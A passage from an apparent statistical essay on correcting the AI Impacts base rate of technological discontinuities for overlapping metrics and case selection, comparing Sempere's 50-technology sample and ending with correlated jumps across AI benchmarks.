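Adding near-copies of a metric cannot change this count, but redefining where one event ends and another begins can. The telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866 count as two events, although Grace notes that Cyrus Field seems to have led all five attempts to lay a cable. The first cable soon failed, and most of the eight-year delay before the next was apparently due to lack of support. Counting the two cables as one event would reduce the total to nine.

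To turn the count of events into a rate, it is better to divide by areas and time than by the number of trends, which counts the near-copies again. Nine of the ten events happened between 1858 and 1987. Over the 150 years from 1850 to 2000, those nine amount to 0.6 events per decade in the whole collection, or about 0.3% per area per year. The rate per year of data is higher, because some areas have no records for part of that period.

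This is about three times the 0.1% a year that AI Impacts gives for trends, partly because an area with several metrics has more chances to show a discontinuity. The calculation also leaves out the millennia before 1850, which contain only one of the ten events.

### Giving each area equal weight

A researcher can also find the share of trends that jumped in each area, then average those shares. The share is 0.5 for ship size and explosives, 0.75 for structure height, and 1 for Atlantic crossing, bridge span, altitude and superconductor temperature. It is 0 for the other 12 areas. The average across all 19 areas is 5.75 ÷ 19, or 30%.

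This is the expected rate for someone who picks an area at random and then one of its metrics at random. It assumes the areas are independent and equally relevant, but makes no assumption about the correlation between metrics. Adding metrics to an area doesn't give it more weight, though it can change the rate within that area.

The method's result depends on how researchers divide technologies into areas. Counting the Atlantic records as three areas instead of one adds two areas, both with jumps, and raises the rate to 7.75 ÷ 21, or 37%. The uncorrected share of trends does not depend on these boundaries.

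*Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) describes a way to get a margin of error from such averages by treating each group's estimate as a single observation. Dividing the standard deviation of the 19 area shares by the square root of 19 gives a standard error of 9.9 percentage points. The resulting interval of 10–51% is rough, because the theory behind the method assumes large groups with limited dependence inside each, and these areas contain only one to four trends.

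#### Using only one metric per area

Picking one metric per area, as Murdock and White did for cultures, is simpler but wastes data and makes the result depend on the choice. The Atlantic area and the three single-trend areas that jumped would count as jumps whichever metric the researcher picked. Ship size, structure height and explosives would count only if the researcher picked a metric that jumped. The total could therefore be anywhere from 4 to 7 of the 19 areas, or 21% to 37%. If the researcher picked at random, the most likely total would be 6, with a probability of 44%.

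Choosing the metrics before seeing the results would prevent a researcher from picking the answer, but another equally reasonable choice could still give a different rate. Averaging over all choices gives 30% again, so equal weighting is usually better if data on all the metrics are available.

### Counting areas with at least one jump

Seven of the 19 areas had at least one jump (37%), or nine of 21 if the Atlantic records are counted separately (43%). Counting by area suits a forecaster who wants to know whether a technology will jump on any metric that someone examines. It assumes researchers searched each area equally well, which they did not, and the rate tends to rise with the number of metrics.

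One way to correct for overlap is to compare the same number of metrics from each area. Ten areas have at least two metrics. With one metric chosen at random from each, 28% of the areas would show a jump on average. With two from each, 38% would show at least one jump, and using all the metrics raises this only to 40%. The third and fourth metrics add little here because any two height metrics, or any two Atlantic metrics, include at least one that jumped, and so do most pairs of ship metrics. They might add more in another collection.

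### Leaving areas out

Removing one area at a time shows how much the answer depends on each.

| Area left out | Trends that jumped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 38 | 32% |
| Atlantic crossing | 9 of 35 | 26% |
| Structure height | 9 of 34 | 26% |
| Ship size | 10 of 34 | 29% |
| Explosives | 11 of 36 | 31% |
| Telecommunications | 12 of 35 | 34% |
| Syphilis | 12 of 34 | 35% |
| Atlantic crossing and structure height | 6 of 31 | 19% |

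Removing any single area leaves the rate between 26% and 35%. Removing both Atlantic crossing and structure height, which together account for half of the trends that jumped, lowers it to 19%.

The areas left out to get 19% stand out partly because they jumped so often, so 19% is not a corrected estimate. One could equally justify removing the syphilis, telecommunications and accelerator trends, because they are ten trends from only three areas, and that would give 12 out of 28, or 43%. Leaving areas out shows how much the estimate depends on them, but not whether they belong in the sample.

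### Cluster-robust standard errors

Cluster-robust methods keep the original estimate and correct its margin of error. They allow any pattern of correlation within a group, but they assume that different groups are independent and that the researcher has assigned each trend to the right group. Economists use them for workers in the same firm or pupils in the same school.

For a share, the calculation starts with each area's surplus, the number of its trends that jumped minus the number expected at the overall rate. At 32%, the four height trends should include 1.26 jumps. They include three, so the surplus is 1.74. If area i has nᵢ trends, yᵢ of which jumped, the usual formula is

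variance = [G ÷ (G − 1)] × Σ(yᵢ − nᵢp)² ÷ N²

where G is the number of areas, N the number of trends and p the overall share. With 19 areas, the standard error is 10.3 percentage points. This is close to the 10.1 from the design effect but doesn't require a single correlation for every area. About half of the total comes from Atlantic crossing and structure height.

MacKinnon and colleagues report that a version based on leaving out one group at a time is generally more reliable:

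variance = [(G − 1) ÷ G] × Σ(share without area i − overall share)²

This gives 10.6 points. Because there are few areas, the interval uses Student's t distribution with 18 degrees of freedom, which raises the multiplier from the usual 1.96 to 2.10. The resulting interval is 9–54%.

#### Bootstrapping whole areas

A *cluster bootstrap* estimates the uncertainty by resampling. It draws 19 areas at random, allowing repeats, takes all the trends in each, and recalculates the share. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the results approximates the margin of error. Drawing individual trends instead would hide the correlation between trends in the same area.

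With so few areas, the resamples differ a lot from the original. About 36% of them would contain no Atlantic trends, while 26% would contain the whole Atlantic area at least twice. The number of trends would also vary, usually between about 28 and 48.

MacKinnon and colleagues prefer the *wild cluster bootstrap* for ordinary regressions. To test whether the true rate could be, for example, 10%, it calculates each area's surplus over 10%, randomly reverses the sign of the surplus for whole areas, and checks how often the result is as extreme as the real one. Every area stays in the calculation, so the area sizes never change. With 19 areas there are 524,288 combinations of signs, few enough for a computer to try them all.

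#### When there are too few groups

No particular number of groups guarantees a reliable result. The usual formula can work fairly well with 20 similar groups but fail with 200 dissimilar ones, according to MacKinnon and colleagues. In one set of their simulations, a single group contained half of the observations. A test designed to give false positives 5% of the time gave them nearly 50% of the time, even with 201 groups. The largest areas in the AI Impacts collection each contain only 11% of the trends, but dozens of near-copies of one metric would create this problem.

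Comparisons are less reliable still when one side has few groups. The collection contains two AI trends, chess programs and image recognition, and neither jumped. Of the other 36 trends, 12 jumped (33%). Because the two AI trends happened to agree, the usual cluster-robust formula treats the AI rate as known to be exactly zero. It therefore gives a standard error of only 10.9 points for the difference between the two rates, which makes the difference appear significant at the 1% level.

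*Randomisation inference* gives a more sensible answer than the absurd one from the usual formula. It calculates how often the same result would occur if the "AI" label were assigned to two areas at random. Of the 171 possible pairs among the 19 areas, 66 (39%) contain no jump, so the two smooth AI trends are hardly any evidence that AI jumps less often than other technologies. The method works best when any area could have received the label, which is doubtful here.

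#### How broadly to group the trends

If the areas are too narrow, the method misses some of the correlation and the interval is too short. If they are too broad, there are fewer groups, so the interval becomes less reliable and is often wider than necessary. One common rule is to use the broadest practical grouping, and another is to use the grouping with the largest standard error. MacKinnon and colleagues consider the second rule safer when there are few groups.

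Both rules favour 19 areas over 21, which raises the standard error from 9.5 to 10.6 points. A researcher worried about shared ancestry could also combine ship size, Atlantic crossing, altitude, airspeed and land speed into a single area for vehicles. That would leave 15 areas and raise the standard error to 12.9 points, with an interval of 4–59%. This grouping is probably too broad, since one area would contain more than a quarter of the trends, but it shows that the margin of error depends on how much technologies derive from one another.

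Trends can also share a period without sharing a technology. The First World War produced the Paris Gun, a German cannon that set an altitude record in 1918. The war also delayed a newspaper's prize for the first non-stop Atlantic flight, which Alcock and Brown made in 1919. *Two-way clustering* allows for links through both technology and period. It adds the variances from grouping by area and by period, then subtracts the variance from grouping by both at once to avoid double counting. It would suit a dataset of jumps by year, although its statistical theory is less settled.

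### A multilevel model

A multilevel model gives every area its own underlying rate and estimates how much these rates vary. In a common version, the rate pᵢ in area i is given by

log[pᵢ ÷ (1 − pᵢ)] = μ + uᵢ

where μ sets the typical rate and uᵢ is a random effect, a departure from the typical rate that all the metrics in the area share. The model assumes that the uᵢ follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero. It also assumes that metrics within an area are independent once one knows the area's rate.

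The main advantage of a multilevel model is *partial pooling*, which combines an area's own record with the overall rate and relies more on that record when the area has more trends. Treating each area separately would imply that bridge metrics always jump, since the only one in the collection did. Pooling all the areas would give bridges the same 32% rate as syphilis.

The calculation is easier if the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Then

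estimated rate in area i = (yᵢ + cM) ÷ (nᵢ + c)

where M is the average rate across areas and c = (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ, with ρ the correlation within areas. At a correlation of 0.48, M is 30% and c is 1.08. It is as if each area had about one extra trend, with 30% of a jump.

| Area | Trends that jumped | Raw share | Partially pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic crossing | 3 of 3 | 100% | 82% |
| Structure height | 3 of 4 | 75% | 65% |
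| Bridge span | 1 of 1 | 100% | 64% |
| Ship size | 2 of 4 | 50% | 46% |
| Chess programs | 0 of 1 | 0% | 16% |
| Telecommunications | 0 of 3 | 0% | 8% |
| Syphilis | 0 of 4 | 0% | 6% |

These rates estimate the chance that another metric from the same area, chosen in a similar way, has a jump somewhere in its history. They differ greatly between areas, so a forecaster who already knows how one metric of a technology behaved should not use the general 30% for another metric of that technology.

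For a new area, the model can also estimate the chance of at least one jump among several metrics. With four metrics that each have a 30% chance of a jump, the chance of at least one is 52%.

The pooled rates depend heavily on the correlation. For an area whose only trend jumped, the estimate is 64% at a correlation of 0.48, but 48% at 0.25 and 83% at 0.75. The data can't rule out a correlation of 0.25 or 0.75. The average rate stays at about 30–31% in all three cases.

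A model in which a shared effect is equally strong for every member of a group may also be too simple, as MacKinnon and colleagues think it almost certainly is for most economic data. They describe a factor model in which a common shock affects some members more than others. That could suit explosives, where nuclear fission greatly increased energy per weight but not, as far as anyone can tell, value for money. Estimating a separate strength for every metric would need far more data than 38 yes-or-no results.

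### Methods from meta-analysis

Researchers who combine the results of many studies often find several related results in the same study. A drug trial might report both pain and mobility for the same patients, for example. Larry Hedges, Elizabeth Tipton and Matthew Johnson proposed a widely used solution in 2010. In one version, the weight of each result is

1 ÷ [k × (v + τ²)]

where k is the number of results in the study, v is their average sampling variance, and τ² is the variance of true effects between studies. Dividing by k prevents a study with ten results from having ten times the influence of a study with one. The method then calculates cluster-robust standard errors, which remain valid even if the assumed correlation is wrong, provided that there are enough studies.

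If we treat areas as studies and assume the same variance for all 38 trends, these weights give each area equal influence. The rate is therefore 30% again, and the method has the same problem when there are few groups. Pustejovsky and Tipton developed a small-sample correction for testing several hypotheses together. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, simulations suggest that this correction rarely produces too many false positives but often makes tests too cautious.

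A *three-level model* is more informative when each result has a size as well as a yes-or-no answer. For metric j of technology i, it takes the form

resultᵢⱼ = μ + uᵢ + vᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here uᵢ is the difference between technologies, vᵢⱼ is the difference between metrics of one technology, and eᵢⱼ is measurement error. The model could estimate the average size of a jump and show whether sizes vary more between technologies or within them.

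The model would need a standard error for each jump, which AI Impacts does not provide. It also usually assumes that measurement errors are independent. The three height trends rely on the same doubtful ziggurat, so their errors are not independent, and the shared error would appear in the results as a real feature of structure heights.

### Effective numbers from a correlation matrix

Some methods reduce a set of correlated metrics to an effective number of independent ones. They start from a correlation matrix, a table of the correlation between every pair of metrics. Each of the matrix's *eigenvalues* measures the variation in one of several uncorrelated combinations of the metrics, and the eigenvalues add up to the number of metrics. Three independent metrics have eigenvalues of 1, 1 and 1, while three exact copies have 3, 0 and 0.

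If three metrics all have correlations of 0.8 with each other, the eigenvalues are 2.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Most of the variation is common to all three metrics, but different formulas turn these numbers into different answers:

- The design-effect formula gives 3 ÷ 2.6 = 1.15. It measures how precisely the metrics' average estimates a rate. The average contains all of the common variation, so only the largest eigenvalue matters.
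- The participation ratio is the square of the eigenvalues' sum divided by the sum of their squares, or 9 ÷ 6.84 = 1.32. It measures how widely the variation is spread across different combinations.
- Nyholt's formula is 1 + (M − 1) × (1 − V ÷ M), where M is the number of metrics and V is the variance of the eigenvalues. Here V is 1.92, so the answer is 1.72. Dale Nyholt designed it in 2004 for genetic studies that test many neighbouring DNA variants and need to limit false positives.

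The differences grow with the number of metrics:

| Metrics, all with correlations of 0.8 | Design-effect formula | Participation ratio | Nyholt's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.15 | 1.32 | 1.72 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.48 | 4.24 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 36.6 |

If r is the correlation, the first formula never exceeds 1/r and the second never exceeds 1/r². Nyholt's formula has no upper limit, because it adds 1 − r² for each new metric. This may be a reasonable precaution for someone running a hundred tests, but it would greatly exaggerate how much we can learn about the base rate from a hundred metrics of one technology.

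For the 38 trends, with a correlation of 0.48 within areas and zero between areas, the design-effect formula gives an effective count of 21 independent trends and the participation ratio gives 28. Nyholt's formula gives 38 when applied to the whole collection, as if the trends hardly overlapped, and 34 when applied to each area separately and summed. Only the design-effect formula gives the right sample size for the margin of error around a share.

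The full matrix is also hard to use in practice, because estimating a separate correlation for each pair of metrics requires repeated observations of both, such as their yearly changes. A yes-or-no result for each trend's whole history provides only one observation per metric.

### Fitting one break to all the metrics

The methods so far take a list of jumps as given. A researcher could instead look for jumps in all of a technology's metrics at once, by fitting

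log yᵢₜ = aᵢ + bᵢt + dᵢSₜ + eᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the value of metric i in year t. Each metric has its own starting level aᵢ and growth rate bᵢ. The step Sₜ is 0 before the break date and 1 from then on. All metrics share the same break date, but the size of the jump, dᵢ, can differ. The researcher tries every plausible date, chooses the one that fits best, and checks whether the model fits much better with the break than without it.

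Testing all the metrics together for a shared break estimates whether and when the technology jumped, and counts the jump once however many metrics show it. If the metrics have independent errors, the test can also detect a break too small to stand out from the noise in any one of them. If they share data, the test has to allow for correlated errors, or nearly identical metrics will make the break look far more certain than it is. Trying many dates also produces apparent breaks by chance, so the test needs a stricter threshold than it would for a date chosen in advance.

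The shared date is a strong assumption. In the AI Impacts collection, the only discontinuity common to all three Atlantic trends is Columbus's second voyage, which Grace did not consider robust. The only one common to all four height trends is the Empire State Building, which was 10 to 19 years ahead of the previous trends. If an area counted only when all its metrics had a large robust discontinuity at the same time, none of the ten areas with several trends would qualify. The three single-trend areas with such a discontinuity would still qualify, so the rate would be 3 out of 19, or 16%. This rule has the opposite bias to counting an area when any metric jumps, because each added metric makes the area less likely to qualify. Letting dᵢ be zero for some metrics avoids the problem.

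The equation also assumes that growth returns to its old rate after the jump. Grace found a fairly sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The superconductor record, for instance, rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. A realistic model would therefore let both the level and the growth rate change at the shared date, which requires more data from before and after that date.

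### Choosing a method for a forecast

The average rate across areas is the best starting point for a metric of a new technology, because it doesn't depend on how many similar metrics the collection includes for each technology. Equal weighting and the multilevel model both give a rate of about 30% with 19 areas. Equal weighting is easier to explain and check, while the multilevel model makes better use of areas with several trends.

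If the forecaster already has results for other metrics of the same technology, the multilevel model is clearly better. A previous jump would raise the estimate to about 64%, and a smooth history would lower it to about 16%.

A forecaster interested in several metrics should choose them first, then estimate the chance that at least one will jump. The raw figure of 7 areas out of 19 is a poor estimate of that chance because it combines areas with one metric and areas with four. For questions with a deadline, the number of events per area per year is more useful than any share of trends.

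Cluster-robust errors are best for judging how precisely the published 32% describes trends like those in the collection, and leave-one-out results should be reported alongside them to show which areas affect the figure most. Randomisation inference is safer for comparing two types of technology when either type has only a few areas. A common-break model is most useful for judging whether a particular technology has already jumped.

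## How much does overlap matter beside the way cases are chosen?

After correcting for overlap, the rate of large robust discontinuities in the AI Impacts collection is still around 30%, but this rate applies only to trends like the ones in the collection. Forecasters usually want the rate among technologies in general, but AI Impacts deliberately looked for technologies that had jumped, which probably raised the rate by a factor of three or four. Overlap changes the rate by only a few percentage points and mainly affects the margin of error.

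### How AI Impacts found its cases

AI Impacts started from about ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might have been discontinuous. People offered these in private conversations, in reply to questions on Facebook and Quora, and in response to a bounty on the AI Impacts website. The researchers also searched Google Images for abrupt graphs and noted what the graphs were about. They favoured cases that seemed likely to contain a jump and whose data were easy to collect. When they wrote up the method, they still had around fifty suggestions that they had not started or finished investigating.

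AI Impacts says the resulting set is probably "heavily skewed" towards large discontinuities, so Grace treats the 32% as an upper bound at best.

The size of the bias depends on how much more likely a trend was to enter the collection if it had jumped. If p is the true rate and a trend that jumped was k times as likely to enter, then

share in the collection = kp ÷ (kp + 1 − p)

The true rates that would produce the observed 32% are:

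| How many times as likely to enter (k) | True rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 4 | 10% |
| 10 | 4% |

Some evidence suggests that k was not very large. Grace at first took the difficulty of finding good cases as a sign that jumps were rare. She later gave this less weight, because the project found many discontinuities where nobody was particularly looking, and she concluded that the deliberate search had not been very effective. Inventions reputed to be revolutionary often turned out not to be discontinuous. Some records were also short or poor, so the researchers may have missed jumps, which would make the 32% too low.

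One suggestion could also add several trends to the collection. AI Impacts studied syphilis because its researchers thought penicillin might have caused a jump in something, and this added four trends, all smooth. The researchers were therefore choosing areas rather than individual trends, so one lucky or unlucky choice could count up to four times. The design effect allows for the extra noise this creates, but not for a tendency to choose areas with jumps.

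Sempere had noticed the selection problem in his earlier research. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, he calculated that no passenger ship exceeded the length of the *Great Eastern* for 41 years. But he had heard about the ship because it was surprising, so he warned that it was hard to draw conclusions about base rates from it. He also found four discontinuities in the time needed to travel around the world. He found none in yacht races or Atlantic crossings by liner, and did not intend to research them further. Dropping smooth trends early is a sensible use of time, but it leaves too many discontinuities among the finished case studies, even if researchers chose the topics fairly.

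### Sempere's sample of 50 technologies

In the same piece, Sempere suggested working through Wikipedia's lists of branches of science and engineering instead. *A prior for technological discontinuities* does something similar with 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. The list's editors probably weren't thinking about discontinuities, so they had no reason to favour technologies that had them. The list includes condoms, roller coasters and perpetual motion machines.

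Sempere thought that 19 of the technologies had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big: those in aviation, nuclear technology, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, cars, transistors and the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a technique for copying DNA. He was less sure about transistors than about the other 11.

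Each technology received one judgement, so a technology with several metrics still counted only once. The method could also include jumps that nobody had measured, whereas AI Impacts had to set aside many suggestions for lack of data.

The disadvantage is that the judgements are subjective. *Added techprior database* (Sempere, 2020) counts aviation as a big discontinuity because, in Sempere's view, the Wright brothers were more analytical and capable than anyone before them. This may be true, but it is not a measured departure from a trend. PCR counts because Sempere considers the technique itself a discontinuity, while AI Impacts excludes the first step on a new metric. Sempere also suspected that his interest in discontinuities led him to see too many of them, and suggested pooling several people's assessments.

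### From 24% to about 0.1% a year

The 12 big discontinuities amount to 24% of the technologies. Sempere's guess that a third of them would pass the AI Impacts test reduces this to 8%, which he rounds to about 10%. The guess appears to come from the AI Impacts figure of 32%, which he quotes just before it. If so, his 8% depends on the AI Impacts data, and any correction to the 32% would change it too. Replacing the 32% with 30%, the average across areas, would give 7%, and using 37%, the share of areas with at least one jump, would give 9%.

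Sempere also thinks the robustness test excludes many real discontinuities because the data are poor or ambiguous. His example is the fall in book prices after the European printing press, which AI Impacts did not count as large and robust. So his 10% is an estimate of the share of technologies that would pass the AI Impacts test, and he believes the share with a real jump is higher.

To get a yearly rate, he first calculated the average time between the earliest mention of a technology and its first big discontinuity. This was 1,055 years, which implies a rate of about 0.1% a year. But printing, aluminium and aviation have histories of a thousand years or more, and the only big discontinuity in his data before about 1850 was printing. An average over such long periods is a poor guide to the rate for modern technologies.

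He therefore left out printing and counted from 1750, or from when the technology began if that was later. The other 11 waits ranged from 13 to 163 years and averaged 88, which gives the yearly chance of roughly 1% that he used to reach his overall figure of 0.1%.

This calculation only uses the waiting times of technologies that have already jumped. A technology that will jump in 2100 currently counts as one that never does. An alternative is to divide the number of jumps by all the years in which a jump could have happened. If the 50 technologies had an average of 150 years of history since 1750, they would have 7,500 years in total, and 11 big discontinuities in that time would be about 0.15% a year. A third of that is 0.05%, or half of Sempere's figure.

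Sempere himself doubts that the yearly chance is constant, since there might be a minimum wait after an invention. The waits vary somewhat less than a constant chance would normally produce, with a standard deviation of 54 years rather than about 88. But 11 waits are too few to show whether the chance is constant.

### The reply from AI Impacts

In the comments on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, an AI Impacts researcher thought that Sempere's conversion of 12 big discontinuities into four was reasonable but might give too high a rate. The researcher described the AI Impacts investigation as a series of filters:

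1. All technologies.
2. Candidates that somebody suggested might be discontinuous.
3. Strong candidates that still looked promising after brief research.
4. Discontinuities of more than ten years, according to the data.
5. Large discontinuities that do not depend heavily on the method.

The 32% is the share of cases at stage 3 that reached stage 5. Sempere's 24% is roughly the share of technologies at stage 1 that would reach stage 3. The two figures measure different parts of the process, so multiplying them gives the share of all technologies that would reach stage 5, which is again 8%.

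The researcher could partly check the second step, because AI Impacts had investigated eight of Sempere's 50 technologies. Sempere judged seven of these to be plausibly big discontinuities and the eighth a possible medium one. AI Impacts found discontinuities in three of the eight, all large and robust. Leaving out the possible medium one gives three out of seven, or about 43%, which suggests that 32% is too low for this step. Using 43% raises the product from 8% to 10%.

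Sempere replied that eight cases are very few. If the true rate were 32%, there would be a 28% chance of exactly two confirmations and a 27% chance of exactly three, so he took the result only as a sign that his estimate was in the right range. A standard 95% interval for three successes in seven is about 10% to 82%. Multiplying that interval by 24% gives a range of 2% to 20% of technologies, before allowing for error in the 24%.

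The researcher's other objection was about breadth. If a category such as robotics contains many technologies, the rate for a single technology would be substantially lower than the category's rate.

The researcher thought AI might be one of these broad categories, in which case the rate of about 43% could be appropriate. However, that rate comes from categories that already looked promising, so it would apply to AI only if AI looked equally promising. The researcher also pointed out that a jump somewhere in AI might not matter much for safety, since a sudden improvement in diagnosing cancer seems less worrying than one in predicting geopolitics.

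### How broad is one technology?

The objection about broad categories is another form of the overlap problem. Suppose that a category contains b technologies, each with an independent chance q of a jump. The chance that the category contains at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ᵇ

If a category of five technologies has a 24% chance of a jump, the chance for each technology depends on how correlated they are. It is about 5% if they jump independently and 24% if they always jump together. The chance of a jump in an area likewise depends on how correlated its metrics are. Splitting a category into smaller ones creates more cases, usually with a lower rate, but the new cases may not be separate evidence.

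Sempere tested the objection by classifying a field as broad if it had more than one broad subcategory and also felt broad to him. The percentages he reported correspond to these counts:

| Size of the possible discontinuity | 21 broad fields | 29 narrower fields |
|---|---|---|
| Big | 5 (24%) | 7 (24%) |
| Medium | 6 (29%) | 3 (10%) |
| Small | 3 (14%) | 8 (28%) |
| Probably none | 7 (33%) | 11 (38%) |

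Broad and narrow fields have almost the same rate of big discontinuities, but the margin of error on the difference is about 24 percentage points either way. This is evidence against a very large effect of breadth. If narrow fields had a rate of 10%, and each broad field contained five independent technologies with that same rate, the rate for broad fields would be 41%, and the 31-point gap would probably have shown up. A smaller gap could easily have gone unnoticed. The classification is also debatable, since Sempere counts spaceflight and cars as narrow but aluminium as broad.

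Sempere suggested that breadth might matter less than the formula implies, because an improvement that transforms one subfield may make little difference to the whole field. Making candles 1% better is probably easier than making all of aviation 1% better. A broad field has more places where a jump could begin, but each jump has to be larger to count. Broad fields may also attract more talent and money. Sempere acknowledged that the higher rate of medium discontinuities in broad fields fits the AI Impacts objection to some extent.

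#### Overlap within the sample

The 50 technologies also overlap, though there are no duplicate metrics. The list has separate entries for aviation, rockets and spaceflight, and each has a big discontinuity. Merging them into a single entry for flight would lower the rate from 12 in 50 to 10 in 48, or 21%. Cars, diesel cars, motorcycles and internal combustion engines are also separate entries, but only cars have a big discontinuity. Merging these four instead would raise the rate to 12 in 47, or 26%. Doing both would give 10 in 45, or 22%.

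A single invention can also appear twice. Sempere counts the transistor as one big discontinuity and, as part of his case for radio, mentions the fall in price when transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

Overlap has little effect on the margin of error because few entries are closely related. Besides the two groups above, one could pair radio with transistors, film with photography, paper with printing, rail with steam engines, robotics with automation, and sound recording with multitrack recording. Even if related entries were as strongly correlated as metrics in the AI Impacts areas (0.48), the design effect would be only 1.29, and the 95% interval for the 24% figure would widen from 12–36% to 11–37%. It matters much more whether a third of the 12 is the right share to keep, since keeping a sixth would give 4% and keeping half would give 12%.

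Researchers could limit arguments about breadth by fixing the categories before looking for jumps. They might choose a set of markets, such as lighting or data storage, and include every technology that competed in each. They would still need to define the outcome. *Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010) presents a model for predicting disruptive technologies and emphasises the challenge that technological change poses to established firms. But a technology could ruin those firms through steady improvement, so a rate of disruption could not replace a rate of jumps.

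### Why 24% and 5% can both be right

In a 2021 conversation about technology forecasting and gradual progress, AI researchers repeatedly mentioned a figure of about 5% for a big discontinuity. Sempere objected that his sample gave a much higher base rate.

One participant replied that 24% was reasonable for a big discontinuity at some point in a field's history. The 5% was for a discontinuity at one particular point, when AI systems first reach roughly human-level intelligence. This participant also expected fewer surprises in AI because many people had already worked on it for decades, and said that this discontinuity was far larger than most in Sempere's list.

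The participant also had doubts about some of the 12 big discontinuities. The first aeroplane and PCR were new capabilities that few people had worked on, so they seemed a poor guide to a field with intense competition. The case for the transistor relied on the MOSFET, a type invented in 1959. It eventually became much smaller than its predecessor, but at first it was slower and less reliable. Another commenter pointed out that growth in computing power per dollar had hardly changed at the time.

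The AI Impacts data allow a rough conversion between the two kinds of rate, which removes most of the apparent conflict between them. Grace found that, in trends with at least one large robust discontinuity, such jumps contributed an average of 38% of all progress. If 10% of technologies have one, and a milestone is equally likely to fall anywhere along the path of progress, the chance that a jump carries a technology past that milestone is 10% × 38%, or about 4%. If 24% of technologies have one, the chance is about 9%. The conversion ignores everything specific to AI.

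### Which error is larger?

Selection causes more error in the estimate itself than overlap does. Weighting areas equally changes the 32% to 30%, and using the share of areas with at least one jump changes it to 37%. If correcting for selection lowered the 32% by only five percentage points, trends that jumped would have been just 1.25 times as likely as other trends to enter the collection. That ratio is implausibly low for a project that paid bounties for examples of jumps.

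Sempere's sample suggests a much larger factor. The 37% is the best figure to compare with his 8–10%, because both count each technology once. If both are right, technologies that jumped were five to seven times as likely as the others to enter the AI Impacts collection. This estimate is rough, because it relies on his guess of a third and on his view of what counts as one technology.

Whether overlap or selection widens the interval more depends on what the interval describes. For trends like those in the collection, selection doesn't matter, and overlap widens the interval from 17–46% to 9–54%. For technologies in general, the interval also has to include uncertainty about k.

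These sources of error are easiest to combine using the logarithm of the odds, because correcting for selection then means subtracting the logarithm of k. Suppose there is a 95% chance that k is between 2 and 10. Ordinary sampling error contributes a variance of about 0.12, overlap adds another 0.12, and doubt about selection adds 0.17. The resulting estimate is about 9%, with an interval from 3% to 27%. Ignoring overlap would narrow the interval to 3–23%, and treating k as known would narrow it to 4–21%. So for technologies in general, selection probably also widens the interval more than overlap does, though not by much.

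The range for k is a judgement, and no statistical correction to the 38 trends can replace it. Grace lists as an open question what a more random sample of trends would look like. If researchers drew 50 largely unrelated technologies at random and chose one metric for each in advance, they would avoid most of the problems from both overlap and case selection. If the true rate were 10%, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way.

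## Does the same problem arise when AI benchmarks jump?

AI benchmarks overlap even more than records for ships or towers, because one new model can break many of them on the same day. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing AI models. Each benchmark is a metric, the history of its best score is a trend, and the release of a model is an event. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, points out that Google's table for the release of Gemini 3 in November 2025 showed the model with the best score on nineteen benchmarks. By comparison, no event in the AI Impacts collection produced discontinuities in more than four trends.

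The same thing happened in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The model set a record on a set of puzzle games, discussed below, and the programmer Simon Willison noted large gains on security tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, against 78.5% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, against 30.3%. Counting each of these results as a separate jump would count one model several times.

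The tonnage and displacement of HMS *Warrior* rose together because both describe the same hull, but simultaneous jumps on several AI benchmarks can come from separate advances. A company might improve its model's mathematics, programming and vision through separate projects and then release all three improvements on the same day.

### How closely do benchmark scores move together?

Epoch AI calculated how similarly 17 benchmarks rank the models tested on them. The median correlation was 0.73, where 1 means two benchmarks rank the models in the same order. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds, although Epoch's description of its analysis reverses these two figures. If jumps were correlated as closely as rankings, ten benchmarks would count as about 1.3 independent ones, and adding more would never bring the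 total above about 1.4.

But these are correlations between scores, not between jumps. Models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, so benchmarks that cover a long period tend to have high correlations. Epoch AI partly attributes the high correlations of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to this effect. Suppose that general progress over time explains 73% of the variation in each of two benchmarks, and that the remaining variation is unrelated. Their scores would have a correlation of 0.73, but an unusually good result for the time on one would not help predict an unusually good result on the other. As with growth rates, it would be better to compare what remains after subtracting the trend.

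Another approach is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation. In Epoch's data, this first component accounts for about half of the variation and gives every benchmark a positive weight, so Epoch interprets it as general capability. The second component is only borderline statistically significant. Models score highly on it if they are good at long tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch calls it "Claudiness" because the highest-scoring models are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch filled in many missing scores using the most similar models, which may make the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

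Earlier studies found much the same pattern but differed on the number of factors. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) showed that a few components could summarise the scores of many language models. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that many benchmarks meant to measure safety largely tracked general capability. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another from the same year that found only one. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies the method to 39 models and 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025. It includes time in the analysis because a factor that dominates in one period may not dominate in the next.

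#### One ability or many?

Epoch describes two possible reasons for the common factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want models with all of them, so developers work on everything at once. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both.

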